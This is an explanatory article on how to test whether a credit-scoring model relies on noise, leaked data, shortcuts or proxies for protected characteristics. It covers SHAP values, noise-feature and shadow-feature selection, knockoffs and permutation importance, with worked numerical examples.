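# Testing whether a credit-scoring model relies on noise, shortcuts or proxies

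## How a credit-scoring model works and how it can rely on the wrong features

A credit-scoring model is a formula or computer program that estimates how likely a borrower is to default (fail to repay). Banks, card issuers and online lenders use these models to decide whom to lend to, how much and at what price. The model's inputs, called features, include card utilisation (the share of a card's limit that the applicant has used), income, past late payments and perhaps postcode. Training sets each feature's weight based on its association with default among earlier borrowers.

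That link can mislead because it may be random noise, an accident of how the lender kept its records, or a result of the feature standing in for race, sex or age. These are protected characteristics, which means lenders are not allowed to base decisions on them, with some exceptions for age.

### From an application to a decision

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan. The lender takes her income and address from the form and buys her repayment history from a credit bureau. Her utilisation, the share of her available credit that she is using, is 85%. The model uses this and her other features to compute a default probability of 12%. The lender declines her application because its limit is 10%.

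Logistic regression is the simplest common way to turn features into a probability. It multiplies each feature by a number, its coefficient, and adds the products to a constant. It then converts the sum, z, into a probability using p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For example, a model might have utilisation as its only feature, with a constant of −3.7 and a coefficient of 0.02 per percentage point. At 85% utilisation, z is −2.0 and the default probability is about 12%. At 30% utilisation, z is −3.1 and the probability is about 4%. With several features, each coefficient describes the effect of one feature while the others stay fixed, so it depends on what else is in the model. Past late payments often go together with high utilisation, so adding them to the model will usually shrink the coefficient on utilisation.

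Many lenders turn such a regression into a scorecard, a table that gives points for each range of each feature. FinRegLab's *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021), a guide from a US nonprofit that tests financial technology, describes one method in which the lender first cuts a feature into ranges. For each range, the lender divides the share of good borrowers who fall in it by the share of bad borrowers who do, and replaces the range with the logarithm of the result. It then fits the regression to these values and converts the results to points.

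A decision tree sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no tests. In FinRegLab's example, the tree first checks whether the applicant's existing credit score is at least 700. If so, it approves anyone with utilisation under 80%. If not, it declines applicants who have filed for bankruptcy and checks utilisation for the rest. Gradient boosting combines many trees, often hundreds, by fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The prediction is a weighted sum over all the trees. Such a model can learn that high utilisation matters more after a bankruptcy than before one, without anyone specifying that interaction. The drawback is that no single coefficient describes the effect of utilisation.

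### Measuring how well a model ranks borrowers

Developers fit a model on a training sample of loans and check it on a held-back test sample. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Lenders often quote the Gini instead, which is 2 × AUC − 1, so an AUC of 0.75 is a Gini of 0.50.

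AUCs in credit scoring are well below the perfect score of 1. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods on 14 default datasets. The best gradient-boosting program, CatBoost, had a mean AUC of 0.750. TabPFN-3, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables, reached 0.764 with no tuning. Even so, they write that only linear models, which include logistic regression, could claim to be the industry standard. The AUC also does not measure whether the predicted probabilities are right on average. TabPFN-3 ranked first but understated the default rate in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points.

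If the developer draws the test sample at random, it comes from the same months as the training sample and shares their peculiarities. An out-of-time sample, made up of loans issued after the training period, is a harder test. In *PaMIR*, a collection of 19 public credit datasets, Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) point to a problem with a benchmark that trains on loans issued before 2016 through LendingClub, a US online lender, and tests on loans from 2016. A loan made in December 2015 had no known outcome when 2016 began, so a real lender could not have trained on it. A realistic split leaves a gap between the training and test periods that is long enough for the outcomes of the training loans to be known.

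Neither kind of sample usually includes applicants the lender rejected, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Lenders sometimes fill in guessed outcomes for them, but a test on past loans still mostly covers applicants whom an earlier model or loan officer approved.

### Importance scores

An importance score measures how much a model's output or accuracy depends on a feature. For tree models, the score that takes the least computation is split gain, which is the total drop in prediction error across all the splits on that feature. Most tree software reports it.

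*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses a toy tree to show that gain can rank features in the wrong order. The tree gives a patient a risk score of 90 for fever and cough together, 10 for cough alone and 0 otherwise. Cough matters more, because it raises the score by itself and fever does not. But the tree splits on cough first and fever second. With equal numbers of patients in the four combinations of symptoms, the cough split lowers the mean squared error by 625 and the fever split lowers it by 800, so gain ranks fever higher because of the order of the splits.

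Their remedy is the SHAP value, the share of one prediction credited to a feature, averaged over the orders in which features could be added. In a two-feature version of the earlier example, the model uses only utilisation and postcode to predict the woman's 12% default probability. The average prediction across all applicants is 5%. Given only her utilisation, the expected prediction is 9%, and given only her postcode, it is 7%.

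| Order | Credit to utilisation | Credit to postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation first | 9 − 5 = 4 points | 12 − 9 = 3 points |
| Postcode first | 12 − 7 = 5 points | 7 − 5 = 2 points |
| Average | 4.5 points | 2.5 points |

The two credits add up to 7 points, the difference between the average of 5% and her 12%. With M features, the same calculation sums over every set S of the other features. Each term is the change in the expected prediction when the feature joins S, multiplied by |S|!(M − |S| − 1)!/M!. In the toy tree, a patient with both symptoms gets 35 points for cough and 30 for fever, correctly ranking cough above fever. Twenty features have about a million subsets, but Lundberg and colleagues found a faster method that uses the structure of trees and handled 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds per prediction.

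SHAP values describe single decisions. Analysts average their absolute values over many applicants to get one importance score per feature for the whole model, as FinRegLab's *AI FAQS* explain.

A strictly calculated SHAP value can be nonzero even for a feature that the model ignores. If people in one postcode tend to have high utilisation, knowing the postcode shifts the expected prediction, even in a model that uses only utilisation. The fast tree method avoids this because it gives zero to any feature on which no tree splits. A more basic limitation is that SHAP values divide up a prediction whether or not the prediction is any good. We therefore can't tell from the 2.5 points for postcode whether postcode has a sound link with repayment, and there are at least four ways in which it might not.

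### Four faults

Fitting noise is the simplest way for a model to rely on the wrong features. Suppose a lender leaves the last digit of the application number in its data. One node of a decision tree holds 40 borrowers, five of them have a number ending in 7, and four of those five happened to default. A deep enough tree will split on that digit. The pattern does not hold for new loans, so the AUC is lower on the test sample than on the training sample. The drop measures the size of the problem but does not identify the feature that caused it.

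Leaked information is data recorded after the lending decision. LendingClub's public records, for example, include the total each borrower has paid back, which becomes known at about the same time as the outcome, so *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) drops it. Other leaks are harder to spot. In the loan book of Bondora, a lender active in Estonia, Finland and Spain, Liashkov and colleagues identified 31 columns that nobody could have filled in when the application arrived. Their earlier rule, which dropped any column with an AUC above 0.95 by itself, would have caught only one of them. The other 30 together predicted default perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, compared with 0.768 for the 46 features available at application.

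The same team found a stranger leak in loans backed by the US Small Business Administration. Loans that ran their full course have terms that are multiples of 12 months, while most loans that failed do not. The default rate is 3.6% among loans whose term is a multiple of 12 months and 87.7% among the rest. Testing on a held-back sample doesn't reveal the leak, because the sample contains the same columns. It helps to check when the lender could first have known each feature.

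Even that question leaves room for judgement. *PaMIR* keeps Bondora's own estimate of default risk because the estimate existed when the loan began. *P2P Loan acceptance and default prediction with Artificial Intelligence* (2019) leaves out LendingClub's grade and interest rate because they result from the assessment the model is supposed to make.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts default in the training data because of an accident that will not hold when the model is in use. Suppose a branch recorded incomes in thousands for one year, so that 30,000 became 30, and made many bad loans that same year. A model trained on those records will assign a higher risk of default to an income of 30. The recorded income was available at the time of the decision, so this is not a leak, and the pattern also appears in a random test sample. The pattern stops holding when the branch corrects its forms.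 An out-of-time sample reveals the fault only if the branch made the correction before the sample starts.

A standard research dataset contained this kind of shortcut for years. HMEQ, a table of 5,960 home-equity loans, has quirks of number formatting and missing values that separate defaulters from the rest with an AUC of 0.953. *PaMIR* excludes it, and another benchmark retired it in September 2026. It is also one of the 14 datasets over which Baesens and colleagues average their results. All the methods they compared could exploit the same quirks, so the ranking may well hold, but part of the average AUC on such data reflects how well the methods detect these quirks. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), which covers image models, notes that failures from shortcuts often fall on particular subgroups while average accuracy stays high. This is another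 reason to care about who bears the errors.

The fourth fault is the proxy, a feature whose predictive power comes entirely or mostly from its correlation with a protected characteristic. The correlation alone does not prove that a feature is a proxy, though people often treat it as proof. An invented town with two racial groups of equal size shows why. Four fifths of group A live in the north, and four fifths of group B live in the south. High utilisation is also more common in group B (50%) than in group A (30%).

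| Borrowers | Default rate, group A | Default rate, group B | Default rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern postcode | 4% | 8% | 4.8% |
| Southern postcode | 4% | 8% | 7.2% |

Postcode predicts default in the town as a whole but not within either group, so it is a pure proxy for race. Members of group A, for example, default at a rate of 4% on both sides of town. Suppose that in another portfolio from the same town, 12% of borrowers with high utilisation default and 3% of those with low utilisation, and that these rates are the same in both groups. Utilisation is also correlated with race, but its predictive power does not come from race, because it predicts default within each group. The test is whether a feature still predicts default among people who share the protected characteristic.

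Courchane and Baines (2019), in *The Use of Cash Flow Data in Automated Credit Underwriting*, examined this question using real lenders' data. One lender had a score built from applicants' bank transactions. Across its 40,911 loans, a model combining that score with a traditional credit score had an AUC of 0.660. The AUC was 0.651 for borrowers who were probably white, 0.638 for African American borrowers, 0.640 for Hispanic borrowers and 0.633 for Asian borrowers. The transaction score by itself also differed between late and punctual payers in every group. This is good evidence that the score is not purely a proxy for race, but weaker evidence that it is not partly one, because a feature can predict within groups and still draw extra weight from the differences between them. The formal proxy test tries to measure that extra weight. The lender also inferred race from surname and address,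 a method that puts some people in the wrong group.

The same feature can be a shortcut or a proxy, depending on why it predicts default. For example, the channel through which an application arrives can indicate credit risk. If borrowers from a comparison website default more often because of one careless advertising campaign, the channel is a shortcut. If the site's users belong mostly to one ethnic group and the channel doesn't predict default within groups, it is a proxy. FinRegLab reports that lenders often exclude the channel because they consider it unfair, even though it is predictive. Relman Colfax, the law firm that monitored the online lender Upstart, treats the use of proxies and unequal outcomes as separate legal risks, either of which can occur without the other.

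### What the tester has access to

The possible tests depend on what the tester can do with the model. A lender's own staff have the training data and the code, so they can usually retrain the model after adding a column of random numbers, planting a shortcut or leaving out a feature. The results apply to the retrained model, which may differ somewhat from the one in use, particularly where two features overlap and the trees could have split on either.

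Someone who can only query a finished model can submit applications and see the scores. They can then test how the scores change when they alter one detail of an application or shuffle a feature across many applicants. They can also estimate SHAP values with general methods, though these are slower than the fast tree method and have some sampling error. They can't use split gain or the fast tree method, since both need the trees themselves.

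Outsiders often have only a file of past applications, the lender's decisions and perhaps repayment records. They cannot test what the model would have done with a different applicant. They can compare groups, and if the file includes features and outcomes, they can fit their own regression. That regression can show whether a feature predicts the outcome, but not whether the lender uses it. Courchane and Baines were in roughly this position. None of the six lenders provided its algorithm, though most supplied records of individual loans. One supplied only summary tables, so the researchers could not assess that lender's effect on protected groups.

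## Adding random features to set a baseline for importance

Importance scores have no natural cut-off. A boosted model with thousands of features assigns some importance to columns unrelated to repayment, so a low score may reflect either a weak but real pattern or chance. To measure the effect of chance, a lender who can retrain the model can add columns of random numbers, called noise features or probes, and check how high they score. If a real feature scores no higher than the random ones, its score is no reason to keep it.

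### Why random numbers score above zero

A tree chooses each split by trying every candidate and keeping the one that reduces the error most. A feature with many distinct values offers many candidates. Suppose a node holds eight borrowers, two of whom defaulted. A column of random numbers puts the eight in a random order with seven places to cut. One of the cuts separates the defaulters from the other six borrowers if both defaulters are at the same end, which has a probability of 1 in 14. A random yes/no flag allows only one split, and the probability that it matches the defaulters exactly is 1 in 128. With 100 columns of random numbers, the probability that at least one allows a perfect split is 99.9%.

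*Understanding Random Forests* (2014) compares this to testing many hypotheses at once, and shows that the error in the measured gain grows as a node has fewer borrowers. A tree is therefore most likely to split on noise in its small, deep nodes.

The tree then calculates the split's gain from the same eight borrowers it used to choose the split. The gain is positive even though the split would be useless, on average, for new borrowers. Boosting repeats this hundreds of times, and once earlier trees have fit the real patterns, the errors left for later trees are mostly random.

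SHAP values have the same problem. In *Powershap*, Verhaeghe, Van Der Donckt and colleagues (2022) list nonzero values for noise features among the shortcomings of the fast tree method. They calculate SHAP values on cases the model has not seen, but this alone is unlikely to help much, because SHAP values don't depend on the actual outcomes and a tree that splits on a random number shifts the predictions for new borrowers too.

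Using the outcomes of held-back cases does help. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (2019) recalculates each split's gain on such cases. *shap-select* (Kraev, Koseoglu and colleagues, 2024), from the payments company Wise, calculates SHAP values on a validation set and then runs a logistic regression of the actual outcome on them. It drops any feature whose coefficient is negative or statistically insignificant, because that feature has moved predictions without reliably bringing them closer to the truth. Adding noise features instead leaves the bias in the scores and measures how large it is.

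The bias depends on the kind of feature. Li and Melikechi (2026) proved in *Just add noise* that when no feature is linked to the outcome, the probability that a tree's first split falls on a continuous feature approaches 1 as the sample grows. The bias persists when the features are informative. In one of their examples, the outcome is the sum of a continuous feature, a two-valued feature and a random error, all with the same variance. The two features matter equally, but the continuous feature's share of the split gain converges to two thirds and the two-valued feature's to one third. The tree can split on the two-valued feature only once along any branch, but it keeps splitting on the continuous feature until it has fitted all the random error. The continuous feature's share therefore includes the gain from fitting that error.

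Their proofs leave out parts of real tree programs, such as the random sampling of rows, so they also ran experiments. One used German Credit, a public dataset with 1,000 rows, 3 continuous features and 17 categorical ones. They added a shuffled copy of every feature and ran a selection procedure designed to keep false selections to 10%. With importance scores from a random forest, which averages many separately grown trees, the procedure selected 6.7 of the 20 shuffled copies on average, including all three continuous ones every time. With scores from XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program, it selected an average of 0.5. Adding a tiny random amount to each categorical value, which gives those features as many possible splits as the continuous ones, brought both averages to zero.

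### The procedure

The basic test has five steps:

1. Add a set of noise features to the training data, for example 50 columns of draws from a normal distribution.
2. Train the model on the real and noise features together.
3. Calculate an importance score for every feature and rank them all.
4. Find the highest-scoring noise feature and drop every real feature that scores no higher.
5. Remove the noise features and retrain the model on the real features that are left.

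An invented ranking shows what can happen:

| Feature | Importance score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 0.310 | Keep |
| Late payments in the past year | 0.220 | Keep |
| Best of the 50 noise features | 0.006 | Threshold |
| Past bankruptcy (yes/no) | 0.005 | Drop |
| Last digit of application number | 0.004 | Drop |

Comparing each feature with the random ones removes the last digit, as it should, but also removes the bankruptcy flag, which may be a mistake. Few applicants have been bankrupt, and the flag offers only one possible split while each noise feature offers thousands, so normally distributed random numbers set too high a baseline for flags.

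### Revolut's study of 6,000 bureau features

The most detailed account of this test in consumer lending comes from Revolut, an app-based bank. *Enhanced Credit Risk Acquisition Scoring via Noise-Augmented Feature Selection* (Ganguly, 2025) describes using the test to build a model for credit card applicants. Ganguly presented the results at a credit-scoring conference in Edinburgh in August 2025.

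The full sample had 2 million records of personal loans, credit cards and overdrafts, about 300,000 of them from Revolut users. Ganguly built the models mainly on the 900,000 credit card records. About 140,000 of these came from Revolut users, of whom about 65,000 had opened a credit facility after joining. Lenders had granted the facilities between January 2020 and July 2022, and the data covered up to 48 months of repayment. Ganguly used 80% of the records from August 2020 to March 2022 for training and 20% for testing, and kept those from April to July 2022 as an out-of-time sample.

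Ganguly started with more than 6,000 features from credit bureaus, added 50 noise features drawn from a normal distribution and trained a model. Ganguly then dropped the features whose SHAP importance was lower than that of the most important noise feature. This single step left fewer than 200 features.

Ganguly compared this method with recursive feature elimination, a common technique that trains a model, drops the weakest features, retrains and repeats. Ganguly made sure both methods ended with a similar number of features, and used the same settings for both in two boosting programs, XGBoost and LightGBM.

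| Program | Selection method | Minutes | Gini, training | Gini, test | Gini, out-of-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Noise features | 5.5 | 0.767 | 0.669 | 0.639 |
| XGBoost | Recursive elimination | 23.0 | 0.758 | 0.669 | 0.636 |
| LightGBM | Noise features | 5.0 | 0.750 | 0.655 | 0.624 |
| LightGBM | Recursive elimination | 21.1 | 0.696 | 0.656 | 0.614 |

The clearest benefit of the noise test is speed, as it took about a quarter as long as recursive elimination in both programs. How much time it saves depends on how many features recursive elimination drops in each round, which Ganguly does not give.

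The gains in accuracy are small. The out-of-time Gini rose by 0.003 with XGBoost and 0.010 with LightGBM, while the Gini on the ordinary test sample stayed the same with XGBoost and fell by 0.001 with LightGBM. Ganguly gives no margin of error for these differences, but a later table has confidence intervals for the finished model that serve as a rough guide. The out-of-time Gini was 68.4% for applicants who passed eligibility checks, with an interval from 67.5% to 69.3%. For Revolut users alone, the interval ran from 62.8% to 66.7%. A gain of 0.3 percentage points is well within the margin of error in both cases. The two selection methods were tested on the same loans, so some of the error cancels out and the difference between them is more precise than these intervals suggest. Still, the XGBoost gain could easily be zero, and the LightGBM gain is promising but not established.

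Ganguly also argues that the method reduces overfitting, but the table does not support this. With XGBoost, the gap between the training and out-of-time Gini was 0.128 with noise features and 0.122 with recursive elimination. With LightGBM, the gaps were 0.126 and 0.082, respectively. A second experiment did show a smaller gap for the noise method (0.090 against 0.236), but it also used Optuna, a program that searches for good model settings, with noise features and a plain grid search with recursive elimination. The settings are more likely than the noise features to explain the smaller gap. The out-of-time Gini in that experiment was 0.644 with noise features and 0.639 with recursive elimination.

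On out-of-time data, the finished model's Gini was roughly 10% higher in relative terms than that of a vendor's score. This compares a whole new model with an outside product, so it is little evidence about the noise test.

Ganguly does not report how a model with all 6,000 features performs, so we cannot tell whether dropping 97% of them raised or lowered accuracy. The study used only one number of noise features and one distribution, and does not report how the results change with a new set of random draws. It is also unclear how many features the noise threshold itself removed. The procedure first removes features with zero importance, which no tree has used, and can optionally drop the weaker of two strongly correlated features. Either step could account for much of the reduction. As next steps, Ganguly suggests matching the noise to each type of feature and searching for the best number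 of noise features.

### How many irrelevant features pass by luck

A feature passes the test only if it scores higher than all 50 noise features. If a real feature has no link to default and behaves exactly like the noise, each of the 51 features is equally likely to score highest, so the real feature has a 1/51, or about 2%, chance of passing.

Even at that low error rate, many irrelevant features can pass when a lender tests thousands. If 5,800 of a lender's 6,000 features were irrelevant in this way, about 114 would pass (5,800/51). If the other 200 were all useful and all passed, the lender would keep about 314 features, more than a third of them worthless. These numbers are hypothetical, as the Revolut study does not estimate how many of its features were irrelevant.

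The figure of 114 is also only an average. The test compares all 5,800 features with the same threshold, the score of the best noise feature, so hundreds can pass when that score happens to be low. If the scores are independent, between about 6 and 337 features will pass in nine runs out of ten. A single run is therefore a poor guide to which features to keep.

Sinha, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *When Features Beat Noise*, prove that an irrelevant feature beats all *l* noise features with probability 1/(*l* + 1). They checked this rule on card-fraud data after shuffling the outcomes, which made every feature irrelevant. The real features beat one noise feature 48% to 51% of the time, close to the predicted 50%, and beat five 18% to 20% of the time, slightly above the predicted 17%. The rule was less accurate on airline-passenger data, where two runs gave 28% and 40% instead of the predicted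 50%. The proof requires an irrelevant feature and the noise to be interchangeable, but the distributions of real features are often quite different from that of normal random numbers.

Adding more noise features raises the threshold, so fewer irrelevant features pass by chance. In the illustration, about 967 would pass with 5 noise features and only 12 with 500. But a higher threshold also removes features with weak but real links to default. Sinha and colleagues saw this happen with a dataset of speech recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. Their method kept just two features and scored 0.154 on a measure of classification quality where random guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 1. A rival method that kept more features scored 0.294.

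### Repeating the test

To guard against a lucky draw, Verhaeghe and colleagues add a single random feature, train the model, and repeat with a new random feature and a new split of the data. For each real feature, they count the runs in which its importance falls below the random feature's average importance, and divide by the number of runs to get a p-value. They acknowledge that this makes the p-value too small. The correct formula adds 1 to both the count and the number of runs. If a feature's importance never falls below that average in 10 runs, their formula gives a p-value of 0, while the correct one gives 1/11, or about 0.09.

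Repeating the test with new random features keeps the result from depending on one set of random numbers, but it doesn't correct for chance patterns in the loans, which stay the same. If the last digit of the application number happens to correlate with default among a lender's past borrowers, it will tend to rank above the random features repeatedly.

Sinha and colleagues train on 150 resampled versions of the data and compare each real feature with the best noise feature in each version. When they shuffle the outcomes, so that any selection is a mistake, a simple test that counts wins selects at least one feature in 85% of trials on the card-fraud data and in every trial on the airline data. Their preferred test, which also accounts for the size of each win or loss, selects none on either dataset. They point out that the resampled datasets share many rows, so 150 wins are much weaker evidence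 than 150 independent wins would be.

A lender with enough data can avoid the problem by repeating the test on separate groups of loans. With 900,000 records, Revolut could have used several groups. Each extra run would have reduced the time saved, and four runs at 5.5 minutes each take about as long as recursive elimination.

### Shadow features and Boruta

Shuffling a real feature's values among borrowers produces a shadow feature with no link to default. The shadow of a bankruptcy flag is another flag with the same number of yeses, so it has the same number of possible splits. This makes it a fairer comparison for the flag than a column of normally distributed random numbers.

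Boruta is the best-known program that uses shadow features. Its developers describe it in *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest* (2011). The program adds a shadow of every feature, which doubles the width of the data, and trains a random forest. *Embedded all relevant feature selection with Random Ferns* (2016) explains that a real feature earns a hit if its importance exceeds that of the most important shadow. Boruta then reshuffles the shadows and repeats the process. It confirms features that earn hits in significantly more than half of the rounds, and rejects and removes those that earn them in significantly fewer. Some features may still be undecided when the program reaches its maximum number of rounds.

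The default cut-off is a p-value of 0.01, according to *Robustness of Random Forest-based gene selection methods* (2013). A feature with an even chance of a hit in each round has a 0.6% probability of getting 16 or more hits out of 20, so 16 hits would be enough in a one-sided test of a single feature. A lender testing 200 features needs a stricter cut-off. The Bonferroni correction, which *Effect of hyperparameters on variable selection in random forests* (2023) applies in each round, divides the cut-off by the number of features, so each feature then needs 19 hits out of 20.

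Boruta does not fully solve the problem with flags. A flag has to score higher than the best shadow of any feature, including the shadows of continuous features, which can score high in a random forest, as the German Credit experiment showed. Comparing each feature only with its own shadow would be fairer.

Boosting allows a quicker variant that needs only one training run. *Probing for sparse and fast variable selection with model-based boosting* (2017) uses a form of boosting that updates one feature's effect at a time, choosing whichever feature reduces the error most. It adds shadow features to the data, stops training the first time the algorithm picks one, and keeps the real features picked before then.

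*Enhancing Credit Default Prediction Using Boruta Feature Selection and DBSCAN Algorithm* (2025) applies Boruta to credit card default. A comparison by Kraev and colleagues is more informative about Boruta's value, although it concerns card fraud. Their data had 284,807 transactions, 492 of them fraudulent, and 30 features. Boruta kept 11 features and took 96 seconds. An XGBoost model with those 11 features made 21 errors on about 57,000 test transactions, while a model with all 30 made 25. Their own method kept 6 features, took 22 seconds and led to 23 errors. The differences in errors are too small to rank the methods, but they suggest that the model could lose more than half its features with little or no loss of accuracy.

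The outcome also depends on the settings. Sinha and colleagues ran Boruta on data from the same public fraud collection, and it kept 93% of the features. Their own method selected 6 features with normally distributed random numbers as the baseline and 9 with shadows, and the models performed equally well. But most features in this dataset are continuous, so it is a poor test of whether shadows are a fairer baseline for flags.

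### Knockoffs

Shuffling breaks a feature's link with default, but it also breaks its links with the other features. Suppose the number of cards a person holds is correlated with utilisation but has no effect on default once utilisation is known. The number of cards then predicts default to some extent and its shadow does not, so Boruta may confirm the number of cards as important. That is correct if the question is whether the feature carries information about default, but a mistake if the question is whether it adds anything to a model that already has utilisation.

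Sinha and colleagues simulated data with 50 features, 20 of which affected the outcome. With 1,000 rows and strong correlations, Boruta selected up to 39% of the features that had no effect of their own. Across the levels of correlation tested, their own method selected between 12% and 29% of these features, and knockoffs selected between 3% and 12%.

A knockoff is an artificial feature that has the same correlations with other features as the real one but adds no information about the outcome. *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced the version now in general use. A program generates the knockoffs from the features alone, without using data on defaults. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of the features and knockoffs unchanged, so the knockoff for number of cards has the same correlation with utilisation as the real feature.

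The lender trains a model on the features and their knockoffs together, then subtracts each knockoff's importance from its feature's importance to get *W*. If a feature adds no predictive information beyond the other features, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, so *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The lender can therefore use the number of large negative values to estimate how many large positive values are due to chance.

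The lender chooses a target *q* for the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected features that add nothing. Gimenez and Zou (2019), in *Improving the Stability of the Knockoff Procedure*, give the rule for the threshold. It is the smallest *t* for which

(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*.

The lender keeps every feature with *W* of at least *t*. Here is an invented example with nine features and a target of 20%:

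| Feature | Importance | Knockoff's importance | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 30 | 4 | 26 |
| Late payments | 24 | 3 | 21 |
| Income | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| Age of oldest account | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Recent credit applications | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Past bankruptcy | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Last digit of application number | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Day of the week | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Number of cards | 5 | 8 | −3 |

The lender only needs to try the sizes of *W* that occur in the table. At *t* = 1, seven features have *W* of 1 or more and two have −1 or less, so the ratio is (1 + 2)/7, or 43%. At *t* = 2 it is 2/7 (29%), and at *t* = 3 it is 2/6 (33%). At *t* = 6, six features have *W* of 6 or more and none has −6 or less, so the ratio is 1/6, or 17%. This is below the target, so the lender keeps those six features and drops the last digit, even though it scored higher than its knockoff.

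The 1 in the numerator means that the lender must select at least 1/*q* features or none at all. With a target of 20%, the minimum is five features. Suppose the lender generates new knockoffs, and recent credit applications and past bankruptcy both drop to a *W* of 1. Only four features now stand out, so the ratio at a high threshold is at least 1/4, which is above the target, and the lender can select nothing, not even utilisation. Gimenez and Zou found settings in which the procedure selected many features in half of the experiments and none in the other half. Running the procedure several times and taking a consensus loses the guarantee on false discoveries. They instead generate several knockoffs of each feature jointly, which lowers the minimum. With two knockoffs per feature and a target of 20%, it drops from five to three.

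Making valid knockoffs is a harder problem for lenders. The method assumes nothing about how features relate to default, but it needs an accurate model of how the features relate to each other. The common construction matches means, variances and correlations, and is exact only if the features follow a joint normal distribution. The simulations described above used jointly normal features, which favours knockoffs. A bureau file doesn't fit that distribution, because it contains flags, counts, rounded incomes and codes for missing values. *Knockoffs for the Mass* (Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) shows that the guarantee can fail even in simple settings when the model of the features is too crude.

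Knockoffs have had some use in credit risk. *Robust Knockoffs for Controlling False Discoveries* (2022) applies them to bond recovery rates, the share of their money that investors get back after a bond defaults. Shadows are much easier to produce for a consumer lender with thousands of bureau features, but they give a weaker guarantee.

### Shortcuts and proxies pass the test

All of these methods look for features that fail to predict the outcome, so a shortcut or proxy passes because it does predict it. In the invented town from the previous section, postcode is a pure proxy for race, and the default rate is 4.8% in the north and 7.2% in the south. With 10,000 loans on each side, that gap is about seven standard errors, while the largest gap among 50 random yes/no flags would typically be about two and a half. Postcode would pass easily, and so would an income field that one branch had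 filled in wrongly during a bad year. Leaked information, such as a loan term that separates defaulters from other borrowers almost perfectly, would rank higher still, near the top.

A faint proxy is more likely to beat the noise when there is more data. Sinha and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a feature whose importance stays above zero as the sample grows will eventually beat the noise almost every time. This is desirable for a sound feature, but it applies equally to a faint proxy. Proxies that a lender with a thousand records would have dropped will pass the test for a lender with a million. Repeating the test or replacing the random numbers with shadows does not help, because the proxy's link with default is real.

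Knockoffs could catch a proxy in one special case, when the tester adds each borrower's race to the data. Postcode in the invented town then adds no further information about default, so its *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. But lenders do not normally include race among a model's features. Without it, postcode adds information that the other features lack, so the knockoff procedure can correctly keep it.

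## Shuffling, replacing and removing the features of a finished model

To test a model with noise features, shadows or knockoffs, the lender has to retrain it with extra columns, because a finished model accepts only a fixed list of features. A reviewer who can only submit applications and read the scores must therefore work with the existing features. For example, the reviewer can give each applicant someone else's utilisation and measure how much worse the predictions become.

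### Permutation importance

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced this method, called permutation importance, in 2001. The tester takes a file of loans with known outcomes, preferably from outside the training sample, and calculates the model's average error. The tester then shuffles one feature among the borrowers, leaves everything else as it was, and calculates the error again. The importance score is the increase, which Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, write in this form:

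importance of feature *j* = (1/N) Σ L(yₙ, f(xₙ with feature *j* shuffled)) − (1/N) Σ L(yₙ, f(xₙ))

N is the number of loans, xₙ is the features of borrower n, and yₙ is the outcome. The model is f, and L is a loss function, which measures the error of one prediction, for example as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. A lender can use the drop in AUC instead. The result of one shuffle depends partly on chance, so it is sensible to repeat the shuffle and average the results.

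The permutation importance of a noise feature averages zero on loans outside the training sample, because shuffled random numbers predict no worse than the originals. Permutation importance therefore avoids the upward bias of split gain.

A reviewer without repayment records can still shuffle a feature and measure how much the predictions change. This can give a different result from measuring the loss of accuracy. If a model deducts points for a feature that has no link with default, shuffling that feature will change many scores but will not make the model less accurate.

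### Other ways to disturb a feature

Conditional permutation shuffles a feature only among borrowers whose other features are similar. Utilisation values, for instance, might be swapped only between people with similar incomes and similar records of late payment. Baseline replacement gives every borrower the same value, such as the training sample's mean, so the result doesn't depend on a random shuffle. Removal with retraining trains a new model without the feature, which requires the lender's data and code. Statisticians call this method LOCO, for "leave out covariates".

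| Method | What the result measures |
|---|---|
| Permutation | How much the finished model's accuracy depends on the feature |
| Conditional permutation | How much its accuracy depends on information that only this feature carries |
| Baseline replacement | How much the finished model gains from the real value compared with a typical one |
| Removal with retraining | How much accuracy the lender would lose by doing without the feature |

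These can be very different quantities, as a model with two copies of the same feature shows.

### A duplicated feature

Suppose the outcome is a feature X plus random error, where X has mean 0 and variance 1, and a linear model gives X a coefficient of 1. Shuffling replaces each borrower's X with an unrelated value X′. The average squared error rises by the average of (X − X′)², which is the variance of X plus the variance of X′, or 2. If the coefficient is b in both the outcome and the model, the increase is 2b².

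Now suppose the data contain a second copy of X and the model splits the weight equally, with a coefficient of 0.5 on each copy. Its predictions don't change, but shuffling one copy raises the squared error by only 2 × 0.5², or 0.5. Removing one copy and retraining doesn't increase the error, because the new model puts the full coefficient of 1 on the remaining copy.

| Method | X on its own | One of two copies | Both copies together |
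|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Replacement by the mean | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Removal with retraining | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Conditional permutation gives zero for one copy because it swaps values only among borrowers who match on the other copy, and those borrowers all have the same value. The last column assumes that the tester shuffles the two copies together, so each borrower receives both values from the same person. If the tester shuffles them separately, the increase is 1.5 instead of 2.

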